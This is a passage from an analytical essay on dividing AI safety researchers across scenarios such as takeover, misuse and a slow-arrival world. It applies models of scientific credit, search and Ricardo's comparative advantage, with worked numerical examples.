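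*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) cites this work and illustrates the danger with peptic ulcers. For decades, researchers disagreed about whether stomach acid or bacteria caused them. Early studies seemed to support acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. Work on bacteria nearly stopped, but a few people continued, and in the 1980s they produced decisive evidence that bacteria were the cause. The example shows that an early consensus can delay the right answer for decades, though not how often a persistent minority turns out to be correct.

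Kitcher gives a similar example from geology. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that no force was large enough to move continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Kitcher thinks this was better for geology, even if their choice was irrational for them as individuals. He adds that perseverance, personal investment in an idea and loyalty to a group can help keep such minorities going. These motives have little to do with expected value, but they can preserve work that researchers would abandon if they all acted on the same estimate.

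### Working for credit

Ambition can have the same effect. Kitcher imagines a second community of chemists who care only about winning a prize for finding the molecule's structure. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize. Each chemist therefore compares methods by dividing each one's chance of success by the number of people using it. Crowding makes a method less attractive even to a chemist who doesn't care what the community achieves.

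To see how well this works, let a method with n users succeed with probability

p(n) = P × (1 − e^(−kn)).

P is the highest chance the method could ever have, and k is how quickly it responds to extra people. Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so their probabilities add. For N chemists, the best number to place on the first method is

n = (kN + ln P₁ − ln P₂) ÷ 2k.

The community should use both methods whenever ln P₁ − ln P₂ is less than kN. This is more likely when there are many chemists, when the methods respond quickly to effort, or when one isn't much more promising than the other.

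Suppose, with invented values, that there are 100 chemists, the ceilings are 60 and 30 percent, and k = 0.05. If all of them use the better method, they have a 59.6 percent chance of success. The best split, 57 to 43, raises that chance to 83.0 percent. Prize-seekers settle at 72 to 28, where no one can improve her own chances by switching, and the community has an 81.0 percent chance. They overuse the better method, but they do far better than chemists who ignore how many others use each method.

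Selfishness is less useful when a method needs a critical mass. Suppose the ceilings are the same, but each method's chance of success rises slowly as the first people join and reaches its ceiling at 30, following an S-shaped curve that Kitcher also considers. If all 100 chemists start on the better method, each has a 0.6 percent chance of the prize. A chemist who left alone would have about a 0.1 percent chance, so nobody leaves. If eight left together, each would have about a 0.66 percent chance, so the move would be worthwhile.

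The prize-seekers stay at a 60 percent chance of success unless they can move together, although a more even split would give them 90 percent. An altruist would switch at once, because the crowded method has 70 more people than it needs and even a small contribution to the other method raises the overall chance of success. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can bring a whole group with her when she switches.

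Researchers who seek credit can also divide themselves well among AI scenarios, at least in the 100-researcher example. Suppose the n people working on a scenario of weight w share credit for its value equally. Each receives w/√n and moves if she could receive more elsewhere. Adding one more person increases the scenario's value by about w/(2√n), half of what each person receives in credit. Because this ratio is the same in every scenario, the split that equalizes credit also equalizes marginal value, so credit-seekers also arrive at 69/17/14.

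This result depends on the square root and on colleagues giving work on each scenario the credit its value justifies. If takeover work earned twice that credit, the researchers would settle at 91/5/4, worth 11.56, about 4 percent below the best allocation. This loss is larger than the one the fifty newcomers caused, and it would persist because nobody would gain credit by moving.

Researchers have used several models to study whether the rules for giving credit can be improved. Under the priority rule in science, almost all the credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it first. Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), argues that this seemingly harsh rule helps society divide its researchers efficiently. In his model, scientists want credit, and the rule rewards a discovery only when it is new. If a second discovery of the same fact adds little, rewarding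 it would draw people into work that society no longer needs. Selfish motives help in this case because the reward roughly matches the benefit to society.

The argument is weaker where a second attempt is valuable. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that Strevens's defense depends on strong assumptions about whether findings can be replicated, and that the priority rule systematically discourages people from checking them. AI safety also needs this checking, since a second team that tests whether a method for controlling an AI system works may learn something important, even if it gets little credit.

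Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, model researchers who choose projects to earn credit. Splitting credit equally among the people on a successful project generally fails to produce the best allocation of researchers across projects. Giving some questions more credit than they deserve can improve the allocation, and so can giving some researchers a disproportionate share, though both practices look unfair. The second is a version of the "Matthew effect", sociologist Robert Merton's name for the tendency of famous scientists to receive extra recognition.

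The first kind could help in Kitcher's example, where 72 of the 100 prize-seekers choose the better method when 57 would be best. If the prize for succeeding with the weaker method were about 60 percent larger, the number choosing the better method would settle near 57. Unequal shares can have a similar effect, because a newcomer who expects a famous colleague to receive most of the credit for a popular project has a reason to choose another one. Credit-seeking can therefore support diversity, but someone must know which way to distort the credit. An arbitrary bonus for takeover work would do harm in the 100-researcher example, as the 91/5/4 split shows.

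Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, look at the decision to leave ordinary research for a race to solve one famous problem. Their scientists want recognition, but they also count the cost of entering and the value of the work they would give up. The more "scientific capital" a scientist has (skill, money, staff and connections), the sooner she is likely to find the answer. Her chance of being first equals her share of all the capital in the race. Her expected payoff is

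(V − xd) × (h ÷ H) − F.

V is the prize, d is the difficulty of the problem, x is the cost of the time she takes from other work, h is her own capital, H is the total capital in the race, and F is the fixed cost of joining.

In one example, V is 20, d is 5, x is 1 and F is 4. Alice has 10 units of capital, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. If Alice and Bob enter, Alice can expect to gain 6 and Bob 1. Carol would lose 0.84 by joining them, so she stays with her ordinary work. More generally, the model predicts that the scientists with the most capital will pursue the big problem and the rest will stay out.

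The number who enter may be too high or too low. A scientist who wins gets the whole prize even if a rival would have found the answer a week later, while society gains only that week, so too many people enter. But a problem may matter much more to society than to the scientists' reputations, and then too few enter. If the model applies to AI safety, status could draw too many people to a fashionable scenario or too few to an unfashionable one, depending on how closely colleagues' admiration follows the good that the work does.

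Bergstrom and colleagues also find that sharing partial results can lead people to stop working on a problem. In their example, Daniela and Elton can both work on a problem with two stages. If scientists publish the first stage as soon as someone solves it, each can decide again whether to continue. Daniela expects to gain from the second stage, but Elton, who has less capital, expects to lose and stops. If only a complete solution earns credit, both stay to the end. The average time to a complete solution is then about 2.3 units, compared with 2.4 when they share. The gain is small and requires a second scientist to keep working, so the example is better evidence that sharing can reduce participation than that secrecy is worthwhile.

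### Searching with shared or private clues

Researchers' goals differ across the models of science, but in most of the models they agree on which project is more promising. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review that covers Kitcher, Strevens and Zollman, concludes that many of the benefits of dividing research come from differences among researchers. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026), a preprint from July, measures what a group can lose when its members stop using different information.

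There are 16 boxes, and one contains a prize. Eight searchers each receive a private clue that names the right box with probability 0.20 and otherwise names one of the 15 wrong boxes at random. Each searcher opens one box, and the group succeeds if anyone finds the prize. Nakajima calculates how often this happens under different rules:

| How the searchers choose | Different boxes opened, on average | Chance that the group finds the prize |
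|---|---|---|
| All open the best guess from the pooled clues | 1.0 | 0.3835 |
| Each sees the pooled clues and wants a share of the prize | 2.7 | 0.5991 |
| Each follows a private clue | 6.2 | 0.8322 |
| A coordinator sends them to the eight likeliest boxes | 8.0 | 0.8594 |

Pooling the clues raises the accuracy of the best single guess from 0.20 to 0.3835, but if all eight searchers then open the same box, seven of them add nothing. If each searcher follows their own private clue instead, the group fails only if all eight are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8⁸, or about 0.168. Eight searchers who ignored their clues and agreed to open different boxes would find the prize half the time, which is still better than all opening the box chosen from the pooled clues.

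Searchers who want a share of the prize avoid the worst of this. If several of them open the right box, they split the prize equally, so a popular box pays each of them less. Nakajima assumes that they can't agree on who goes where and that they all use the same random rule for choosing. If each of the eight searchers opens a given box with probability s, and the pooled clues give that box a probability π of holding the prize, choosing it is worth

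π × [1 − (1 − s)⁸] ÷ 8s.

The searchers adjust their probabilities until every box they use is worth the same, and ignore boxes worth less.

Searchers who choose at random sometimes open the same box. If the prize were certain to be in one of eight equally likely boxes, eight coordinated searchers would always find it, while eight who chose at random would find it 66 percent of the time. In the 16-box problem, the searchers also concentrate on boxes that several clues point to and neglect those that only one clue points to, which private clue-followers do open. In a version with very many boxes and searchers, this neglect accounts for about 96 percent of the difference between private search and prize-splitting.

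The figure of 0.5991 therefore applies to searchers who share information but have no way to divide the work. Other stable outcomes of the same game are better, and the searchers could reach them by choosing in turn or assigning roles. Nakajima also cites and proves a limit on how bad any stable outcome can be. For eight searchers, the best possible chance of success is at most 1.875 times their chance in any stable outcome.

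Giving a searcher the prize only if nobody else opened the right box would also help, because her expected reward would then equal what she added to the group's chance of success. A selfish searcher would make the same choices as an altruist who correctly accounts for how many others choose each box. If the searchers don't randomize, every stable outcome under this rule has them opening the eight most likely boxes, but if they randomize, some may still open the same box.

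Private search works so well only because the clues are independent. When they are, coordination raises the group's chance of success by less than three percentage points. Nakajima then lets each searcher, with some probability, copy a common source instead of receiving a separate clue. If everyone copies, all eight searchers have the same clue, and private search finds the prize only 20 percent of the time. A coordinator who knows this can raise that to 57 percent by sending the other seven searchers elsewhere. Prize-splitting does better than private search once the probability of copying reaches about 0.79.

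An AI safety field in which everyone reads the same few forecasts could be in a similar position. Each member might believe they had judged the scenarios independently, even though their agreement added little evidence. Deferring to the common view does harm even if only some members do it. In the 16-box problem with independent clues, the first searcher to give up her own clue for the pooled guess lowers the group's chance of success from 0.832 to 0.791, because at least one other searcher already has a clue pointing to that box.

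In the model, a second searcher in a box adds nothing. But researchers who prepare for the same scenario can try different methods and check one another's work, and in the 100-researcher example, eight people on one scenario achieve 2.8 times as much as one. The fall from 0.8322 to 0.3835 is therefore too large to use as an estimate of how much crowding harms AI safety.

The paradox also disappears when evidence is abundant. With 1,600 boxes, 800 searchers and clues that are still right 20 percent of the time, about 160 clues would point to the right box and, on average, fewer than one to each wrong box. Searchers who followed the pooled guess would then almost always find the prize. Nakajima expects the problem mainly in areas such as frontier science, where the right answer doesn't stand out so clearly. The wide disagreement over timelines and leverage suggests that AI safety is one of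 these areas.

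## What does comparative advantage add to personal fit?

Real researchers differ, unlike the 100 identical ones in the earlier example, so it also matters who does what. The usual advice is to follow personal fit, meaning how productive someone would be in a role compared with the people who usually take it. Comparative advantage sometimes leads to different advice because it also depends on what everyone else could be doing. The idea comes from international trade theory, and only part of it applies to a research field.

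### Ricardo's cloth and wine

The standard example dates from 1817. Ricardo, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, supposes that England and Portugal can both make cloth and wine, and gives the number of men each country would need for a year's work on a certain quantity of each:

| Country | Cloth | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 |

Portugal needs fewer men than England to make either wine or cloth, yet Ricardo argues that it should make wine and buy its cloth from England, because it gives up less cloth for each lot of wine. The labor that makes one lot of wine could make 0.89 lots of cloth in Portugal and 1.2 lots in England. If a lot of wine trades for a lot of cloth, Portugal gets its cloth for the labor of 80 men instead of 90, and England gets its wine for the labor of 100 instead of 120. Both countries benefit at any rate between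 0.89 and 1.2 lots of cloth for a lot of wine. If the two ratios were equal, neither could gain from trade, however productive Portugal was.

Differences in labor would be a poor guide here because they depend on the size of the lots. Portugal needs 40 fewer men than England for wine and 10 fewer for cloth. If the lot of wine were a fifth as large, Portugal would need only 8 fewer men for wine, and its greater advantage would seem to be in cloth, although neither country had changed. Ratios don't depend on lot size. England needs 1.5 times as much labor as Portugal for wine and 1.11 times as much for cloth.

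Historians disagree about what Ricardo wanted to prove. Morales Meoqui (2023) argues that he used the four numbers only to show that labor does not determine the relative value of goods from different countries. The textbook argument about ratios doesn't depend on Ricardo's intentions.

The argument also works for individuals. In a footnote to *On Foreign Trade*, the chapter with the cloth and wine example, Ricardo describes two men who can both make hats and shoes. One is better at both, by 20 percent in hats and by a third in shoes, and Ricardo says that both will gain if the better man makes only shoes and the other makes only hats. Suppose the weaker man can make 15 hats or 15 pairs of shoes in a week, and the stronger man 18 hats or 20 pairs. If each divides his week equally, they make 16.5 hats and 17.5 pairs. If the weaker man makes only hats, and the stronger man spends a twelfth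 of his week on hats and the rest on shoes, they still make 16.5 hats, but 18.3 pairs of shoes.

### No trade and no prices

Ricardo assumes that goods cross borders freely while capital and labor mostly stay at home. If capital and labor could move too, he writes, it would be better to make both the cloth and the wine in Portugal. His assumption of immobility fits researchers quite well, since they can't transfer their abilities to colleagues.

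But researchers don't trade their work as countries trade goods. Portugal can give up making cloth because it can exchange wine for it, while a researcher who specializes in AI misuse receives no research on AI takeover in return. She has a reason to specialize only if she cares about what the whole field achieves.

A research field also lacks useful prices. In one of Ricardo's illustrations, a merchant who buys cloth for £45 in England and sells it for £50 in Portugal doesn't need to know how many men either country would use to make wine. If England found a much better way to make wine, prices would change, and merchants pursuing their own profit might reverse the trade. AI safety has salaries, but nobody pays an organization in proportion to the harm it prevents, so the best-paid job may not be the one where a person is most useful.

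### Carlie and Dave

In 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*, two people choose between roles without trading anything. The numbers are units of impact:

| Person | Research | Outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

With unlimited room in both roles, Carlie and Dave should both do outreach, for a total of 11. Each can choose the job in which they would do more good without knowing anything about the other.

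Now suppose that a second person in either role adds nothing. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, the total is 8 units. If they swap roles, it is 6. Dave should therefore do research, even though he would achieve four times as much in outreach as in research and Carlie is twice as good a researcher as he is. He gives up 3 units by leaving outreach, whereas she would give up 5.

80,000 Hours calls outreach Dave's "single-player advantage", the job in which he would have the greatest impact if coordination were impossible. It calls research his comparative advantage, the job in which he would have the greatest impact once he takes the possibility of coordination into account. Choosing by personal fit would wrongly lead Dave to outreach, where he is 57 percent as productive as Carlie, compared with 50 percent in research.

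The same numbers could describe a small AI safety team with one post on takeover, in place of outreach, and one on misuse, in place of research. Both people are better at takeover work, perhaps because they trained in machine learning. Carlie would do the misuse job twice as well as Dave, but Dave should take it because the team loses more by moving Carlie away from takeover.

### Why two people may have to swap

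Suppose Carlie has the misuse post and Dave the takeover post, for a total of 6. If Carlie moves to takeover, she adds nothing as the second person there, and the total falls to 4. If Dave moves to misuse, it falls to 2. They can reach 8 only by swapping posts. Single-player reasoning misses this improvement because it holds the other person's job fixed, so each of them can correctly conclude that moving alone wouldn't help.

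Identical researchers never need to swap, but when people differ, the order in which they choose matters. If Carlie chooses first, she picks takeover, Dave picks misuse, and their total is 8. If Dave chooses first, he picks takeover and their total is 6, even though both chose sensibly from the places that were open.

The problem can also arise when a second person in the same role adds something. In an appendix, 80,000 Hours values an arrangement by taking the square root of the total talent in each role and adding the results. With the numbers in the table, the wrong arrangement is worth 3.41. Its value falls to 3.32 if only Carlie moves and to 1.73 if only Dave does, but rises to 3.65 if they swap. Staying put now loses about 6 percent of the possible value, compared with 25 percent in the one-place case.

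An employer can sometimes make the swap happen. If the takeover team replaces Dave with Carlie, the total rises from 6 to 7, then to 8 when Dave takes her old job. The pair are stuck only if Dave keeps his place when a better candidate appears, which is common enough with long grants and secure jobs.

In larger groups, raising total output may require more than two people to change jobs at once. Suppose three people sit in a circle, and each produces 2 units in their present job. Each would produce 3 in the job of the person on their left and nothing in the job of the person on their right. If any two swapped jobs, the total would fall from 6 to 5, but if all three moved one place to the left, it would rise to 9.

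### Ratios or differences?

In the one-place case, Dave moves to research because the difference between his two outputs, 3, is smaller than Carlie's, 5. This is not an application of Ricardo's rule, which compares ratios. Dave is 4 times as productive in outreach as in research, and Carlie only 3.5 times, so by ratios his comparative advantage is in outreach.

Heckman (2023), in *Notes on “Assignment Problems and the Location of Economic Activities”*, explains a 1957 paper by the economists Koopmans and Beckmann in which each firm can take only one worker. In one of his examples, the first worker produces 1 unit at firm A or 9 at firm B, and the second produces 2 at A or 11 at B. By ratios, the first worker has the comparative advantage at firm B, but sending him there and the second worker to A produces a total of 11, while the opposite assignment produces 12. Heckman concludes that opportunity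 cost decides such problems, and that comparative advantage in the ratio sense may or may not agree with it.

The two rules also treat general ability differently. If Carlie were half as productive in both roles, her ratio would still be 3.5, so Ricardo's rule would assign the roles as before. The difference rule, however, would now give outreach to Dave, because 4 + 1 is more than 3.5 + 1. At her original productivity, Carlie gets the outreach place under the difference rule partly because she is the stronger worker overall.

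Ratios matter when the two kinds of work are complementary, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. Research on preventing misuse may achieve little unless somebody persuades companies to adopt the results, and the persuader needs results to offer. We can represent this simply by multiplying the two outputs. The product is 7 × 1 = 7 if Dave does research and 2 × 4 = 8 if he does outreach, so he should do outreach after all. The comparison depends on ratios because 2 × 4 is greater than 7 × 1 exactly when 4 ÷ 1 is greater than 7 ÷ 2.

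A similar result holds for trade. According to the economist Ronald Jones, an efficient assignment of countries to goods maximizes the product of their productivities, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms (reported in MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.581 International Trade*, 2013).

The appendix by 80,000 Hours also multiplies the outputs but still sends Dave to research. It gives him 3 units in outreach instead of the 4 in the main text, so Dave in outreach is worth only 2 × 3 = 6. Below 3.5 units, both rules send him to research. Between 3.5 and 6 they disagree, and above 6 both send him to outreach. The appendix uses a number from the range in which the rules agree, so readers don't see the reversal. The table shows the results with both figures:

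| How the outputs combine | Carlie in outreach, Dave in research | Carlie in research, Dave in outreach | Both in outreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One useful place in each role | 8 | 6 | 4 or 7, depending on who fills the place |
| Square roots added | 3.65 | 3.41 | 3.32 |
| Outputs multiplied | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Outputs multiplied, with Dave at 3 in outreach | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Squares added | 50 | 20 | 121 |

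The last row has increasing returns, and both people should do the work they are better at.

Ricardo's rule also applies if people can divide their time. Extra research should come from whoever gives up less outreach to do it. Carlie gives up 3.5 units of outreach for each unit of research and Dave gives up 4, so Carlie should do the research and Dave should stay in outreach. If total value is the product of the two outputs, the pair do best when Carlie spends about 79 percent of her time on research, which gives 8.64. If total value is the sum of the outputs' square roots, she should spend about a third of her time on research, which gives 3.76. That is more than the pair would get from either way of giving each person one full-time job, even though the two kinds of work are not complementary in this case.

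A large field can divide its work by assigning whole people to each role instead of splitting each person's hours. Suppose it has 50 Carlies and 50 Daves, and its total value is the square root of total research plus the square root of total outreach. The best allocation has 17 Carlies in research and everyone else in outreach. With only one Carlie and one Dave, each in a whole job, the best allocation under the same formula puts Dave in research, so the right person for a role can depend on the size of the field. Choosing the wrong people also matters less in the large field. If it drew all its researchers from the Daves, it could still come within 1.4 percent of the best result. A Carlie could then improve on that allocation by moving to research, without a Dave having to switch roles in return.

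80,000 Hours suspects that comparative advantage may matter less in large populations, because adding one person to a kind of work barely changes the value of adding the next. Each person can then multiply their output in each role by the marginal value of that work and choose the role with the highest result. This single-player reasoning works well if people know the current marginal values.

One of 80,000 Hours' examples fits Ricardo better than the table of Carlie and Dave does. There are 30 people of each type, and each can either do direct work or earn money to pay for it. A Carlie produces 3 units of direct work or donates $4, and a Dave produces 1 unit or donates $2. Each direct worker costs $2. If all the Daves earn, their $60 pays for 30 Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn instead, their $80 pays for the other 10 Carlies and all 30 Daves, who produce only 60 units.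 The Daves should earn, even though each brings in half as much money as a Carlie would. Comparing differences doesn't work here, because direct work is measured in units of impact and donations are measured in dollars. The ratios correctly show that a Carlie gives up less donated money for each unit of direct work than a Dave does.

For AI safety, differences are a better guide than ratios when an organization is filling a few jobs that can't be split and whose results add up. Ratios are better when the tasks are complementary and people can divide their time between them, as in a research program where many people each work partly on developing safeguards and partly on getting companies to use them.

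Prices could in principle also produce the best assignment for whole jobs. Heckman shows that some set of wages always supports this assignment, and that each firm needs to know only the wages and what each worker would produce there. For Carlie and Dave, the assignment holds if Carlie earns between 1 and 3 units more than Dave. If she earned 2 units more, the outreach employer would hire her because she would produce 3 units more than Dave there, and the research employer would hire Dave because she would produce only 1 unit more than him there. But this works only if employers profit from the good their staff do, and AI safety organizations mostly don't.

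### When the distinction matters

80,000 Hours gives three conditions under which comparative advantage is likely to change a decision. The first is that roles have diminishing returns or complement one another. If neither is true, as in the case with unlimited room, people can ignore what others can do.

Other people must also respond to one's choice. Suppose Dave will stay in outreach whatever Carlie does, and outreach has only one useful position. Carlie would then add nothing in outreach and 2 units in research, so she should do research, even though the ideal plan has her in outreach. Now suppose Dave might move to research if she joined outreach. The total would be 8 if he moved and 4 if he didn't, compared with a certain 6 if she did research. She should choose outreach only if he is more than 50 percent likely to move.

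Responsiveness depends on whether people hear what the field needs, whether they act on it, and how much they agree about what is best. Agreement is a particular difficulty for AI safety, because a researcher who thinks misuse is a minor danger won't move to fill a gap there, even if someone else covers her present job well. People who disagree about the scenarios therefore have less reason to rely on one another to change roles than members of a team with a shared plan do.

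The final condition is a mismatch between the skills people have and those the community needs. If a community needs equal numbers of researchers and operations staff, and half its members suit each role, everyone can follow personal fit. If 70 percent suit research, some of the extra 20 percent should move to operations, ideally those who would give up least by leaving research. The mismatch can also favor people with rare training. 80,000 Hours imagines a candidate with a medical background, and Greg Lewis is a real example. He is a doctor who favored research on biological risks partly because few other researchers in effective altruism had medical training.

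### Following fit into a lower-ranked scenario

Some people in effective altruism extend the argument to disagreements about priorities. They say people should be willing to work on a problem they consider less important if their skills suit it much better, provided others do the same for them.

Suppose Amira is a machine learning engineer who thinks misuse is the more important scenario, and Ben is a biosecurity specialist who thinks takeover is. Amira would produce 6 units of work on takeover or 3 on misuse, and Ben would produce 2 on takeover or 5 on misuse. If each follows their own priorities, misuse gets 3 units and takeover gets 2. If they follow their skills, misuse gets 5 and takeover gets 6. Each then sees more work done on the scenario they prioritize, so both gain by their own standards, whoever is right about the scenarios. This is much closer to Ricardo's trade than the example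 of Carlie and Dave is, because each person gets something they want from the other.

Each person also has a reason to break the agreement, a problem Ricardo's merchants avoid by paying for each shipment. If Amira values a unit of misuse work at three units of takeover work, the exchange raises the value she places on their combined work from 11 to 21, but going back to misuse while Ben stayed there would raise it to 24. Ben has the same temptation if he values takeover work three times as highly as misuse work. Neither would switch first without the other, and each might doubt that the other would keep to the agreement. Diminishing returns would weaken Amira's temptation to go back, because Ben would already be working on misuse.

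A broken agreement is also hard to undo. Someone who stops donating on another person's behalf can redirect the money next month, but a biologist who has spent five years on someone else's priority can't recover those years. The exchange is especially risky for someone who would gain narrow expertise while her partner gained broadly useful skills. People may also be less motivated when working on someone else's priority, although motivation is presumably not fixed, since many people in effective altruism have changed causes before.

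If two people share the same values and disagree only about the facts, they could also try to settle the disagreement. At least one of them is wrong about which scenario deserves more work, and finding out who could be worth more than the exchange. Trying to settle the disagreement takes time and may fail, so they might reasonably make the exchange as well.

The case for crossing over is stronger when the two scenarios seem close in importance. If Amira thought a unit of misuse work was worth less than two units of takeover work, she would choose takeover even without an agreement, because she produces twice as much there. Two scenarios within AI safety are more likely to seem close in importance than, say, AI safety and animal welfare, where people may think one cause matters hundreds of times more than the other.

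### What individuals can know

People often mistake comparative advantage for doing what they are best at, which can lead to bad career choices. An engineer may know one company's database better than anyone else in the world, but she might still be more useful as a fairly ordinary software engineer at an AI safety organization. If she stays because of her expertise, she is considering the supply of skills but not the demand for them. Dave makes the same mistake if he chooses outreach because he is best at it.

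Someone who understands comparative advantage may still be unable to apply it. A person judging her personal fit for misuse research needs to know roughly how she compares with other misuse researchers. For comparative advantage, she also needs to know how well each of them would do in every other role she is considering. For 100 people and three scenarios, that is 300 figures, and most people know few of them. Hiring managers know more because they see many candidates for the same job, so applying for jobs is often more informative than guessing.

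Guesses about comparative advantage are also likely to be biased. 80,000 Hours warns that people tend to compare themselves with their friends. Someone whose friends are all excellent programmers may decide that programming is not her comparative advantage, even if the field is short of good programmers.

A person's comparative advantage also changes as people join the community. A researcher might take an operations job because nobody else can do it well, then find five years later that several newcomers are better at it and that she has missed her chance to develop as a researcher. 80,000 Hours expects a growing community to become more like the general population. That is a reason to learn skills that are rare in the general population rather than fill a gap that may soon close.

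It therefore advises people to rank their options by single-player advantage first and adjust the ranking only as far as their evidence about other people supports. Its very rough formula multiplies the importance of a role, including the skills and connections it builds, by the sum of personal fit and "relative fit". Relative fit is how good someone would be compared with other members of the community. Personal fit is included partly because other people may not respond. Carlie, for example, can't count on Dave moving to research just because he ought to.

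## How widely should a field spread its people?

A field should spread its people more widely the faster the value of adding another person to a scenario falls. The 69/17/14 split in the 100-researcher example comes from assuming that value grows with the square root of the headcount. If value grows somewhat faster than that, the best allocation puts 95 of the 100 on takeover.

### A formula for the best allocation

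Suppose again that the researchers are identical, and that n people working on a scenario of weight w produce

V(n) = w × n^a,

where a is between 0 and 1. The square root is the case a = 0.5. When a is higher, returns diminish more slowly. Doubling the headcount raises a scenario's value by 41 percent if a is 0.5 and by 74 percent if a is 0.8.

At the best allocation, one more person adds about the same value in every scenario. That marginal value is roughly the slope of V, which is a × w × n^(a−1). Setting the slopes equal and solving for n gives

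n ∝ w^(1/(1−a)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With a = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so headcounts follow the squares of the weights. The squares of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.45 are 1, 0.25 and 0.2025, and dividing 100 people in those proportions gives about 69, 17 and 14. With a = 0.8 the exponent is 5, and the split becomes 95/3/2. Takeover has twice the weight of the slow world in both cases, but it should have four times as many people in one and 32 times as many in the other.

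The table gives the value of six allocations under each assumption. The percentages compare each value with the best one in its column.

| Takeover / slow world / misuse | a = 0.5 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 10.00 (83%) | 39.81 (99%) |
| 95 / 3 / 2 | 11.25 (93%) | 40.20 (100%) |
| 69 / 17 / 14 | 12.05 (100%) | 38.13 (95%) |
| 51 / 26 / 23, in proportion to weight | 11.85 (98%) | 35.53 (88%) |
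| Equal split | 11.26 (93%) | 32.24 (80%) |
| 20 / 50 / 30, in proportion to probability | 10.47 (87%) | 29.26 (73%) |

If a is 0.8, the best allocation beats total concentration by only 1 percent, and an equal split is worth 19 percent less than concentration. Two people can therefore disagree about whether takeover is crowded even if they agree on every probability and leverage estimate. Allocating people in proportion to probability does badly in both columns because it ignores leverage. Allocating them in proportion to weight is the best policy when returns are logarithmic, which is the limit of the formula as a approaches zero.

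Neither value of a comes from measurements of AI safety research, so a field has to choose a split without knowing which value is closer to the truth. A compromise split of 85/9/6 loses only about 2 percent if a is 0.5 and 1 percent if a is 0.8.

80,000 Hours points out that the top areas remain the best places to work until a community reaches its best allocation, and it thought effective altruism probably hadn't reached that point. In the example with a = 0.8, the first ten researchers should all choose takeover, and the eleventh is the first who would add slightly more in the slow world.

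### How far the comparison with investing goes

Investors spread their money to reduce risk. Suppose $100 invested in a company is equally likely to become $200 or nothing. If an investor splits the $100 between two such companies whose fortunes are unrelated, she still ends up with $100 on average, but her chance of losing everything falls from a half to a quarter. She prefers this because losing her savings would hurt more than doubling them would help. A small investor earns the same rate on her last dollar as on her first, so diminishing returns are not her reason for spreading the money.

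An altruist who cares only about the expected amount of good doesn't mind risk, so her reason to spread researchers across scenarios is that the returns to her field's work diminish. If they didn't, she would put all 100 researchers on takeover, however unsure she was that it was the real scenario, because its weight already includes its probability.

Uncertainty about leverage doesn't change her answer either. Suppose takeover's leverage is equally likely to be 2 or 8. The average is still 5 and the average weight is still 1.0, so the best split is still 69/17/14. The uncertainty matters only if people can learn more and move later, or if they are averse to risk.

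Risk aversion can change the allocation a great deal. Suppose an altruist values four times as much good only twice as highly. With square-root returns, she would split the field 34/40/26, because she wants it to achieve something whichever scenario is real. She is averse to risk in what the field accomplishes, but someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes for the world might put even more people on takeover, if that scenario has the worst outcomes.

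In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview for 80,000 Hours, Ord calls choosing a plan to minimize regret a common mistake, though it can also look like prudence. He says a person who spends years on a project that AI makes obsolete may feel like a "chump" but may still have made the right decision in expectation.

Part of the investing analogy does hold. 80,000 Hours argues that if a large donor to a community mainly holds Facebook stock, the other donors should avoid Facebook, and that a donor can reasonably keep all her wealth in one private business if nobody else in the community owns it. Similarly, a field can cover many scenarios while each member prepares for one. Cotton-Barratt recommended this in his 2017 talk, saying that most projects, and perhaps a person's whole body of work, should be planned with a main scenario in mind. He thought that looking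 for work that is generically good on every timeline was a bad strategy, because people notice some of the best opportunities only when they imagine a particular future.

### Two sketches of a portfolio

Cotton-Barratt divided the future into four scenarios according to when radically transformative AI arrives, and suggested different work for each:

| Years until arrival | Suitable work |
|---|---|
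| 0–10 | Direct action by people already in a position to have influence. There is no time to take a degree and then a doctorate. |
| 10–25 | Building careers, networks, institutions and academic fields. |
| 25–60 | Laying solid foundations for technical research and governance, since today's leading people may have retired and academic paradigms may have shifted several times. |
| More than 60 | Building broad institutions that help later people handle problems nobody can now predict. |

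Most reasonable people he knew gave nontrivial probability to all four scenarios. He didn't say how many people should work on each, but he suggested dividing the work between generations. People working later will see the concrete problems of a distant scenario more clearly, so people working now can leave most of those problems to them. People working now have a comparative advantage in building communities and institutions, whose benefits compound. A distant scenario might therefore need a few founders now and most of its researchers later.

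Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that uncertainty about dates is really a smooth curve, which he had divided into scenarios to make it easier to discuss. With square-root returns, the best allocation depends on how the curve is divided. If the slow world in the 100-researcher example is really two scenarios, each with a weight of 0.25 and each needing its own kind of work, the best split becomes 75/5/5/15, and the slow world gets about 9 people in total instead of 17. Logarithmic returns are the only kind for which the total doesn't depend on where people draw the boundaries.

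80,000 Hours did put numbers on a portfolio, though for the causes that effective altruism works on and not for AI scenarios. Its rough estimate of the ideal allocation is:

- 40 percent in the most effective area
- 23 percent in the one or two next most effective areas
- 12 percent in research on which problems matter most
- 15 percent across neglected areas that might become top priorities
- 10 percent in areas with a high probability of success

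The estimate assumes that everyone agrees on the priorities and that each area has similar room for more people. 80,000 Hours warns that any of the numbers could easily change by ten points or more, which is enough to put the last three in any order. The numbers are informed guesses and are unsuitable as a target for AI safety.

These percentages can still serve as a check on the formula. With square-root returns, a ratio of 40 to 23 would mean the top area has 1.3 times the weight of the second. If two areas share the 23 percent equally, the top area has 1.9 times the weight of each. So the estimate suits a community whose best options have fairly similar weights. The estimate also gives 27 percent to priorities research and speculative areas. The formula can't justify that share because it takes the weights as known.

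### Information, expertise, disagreement and reputation

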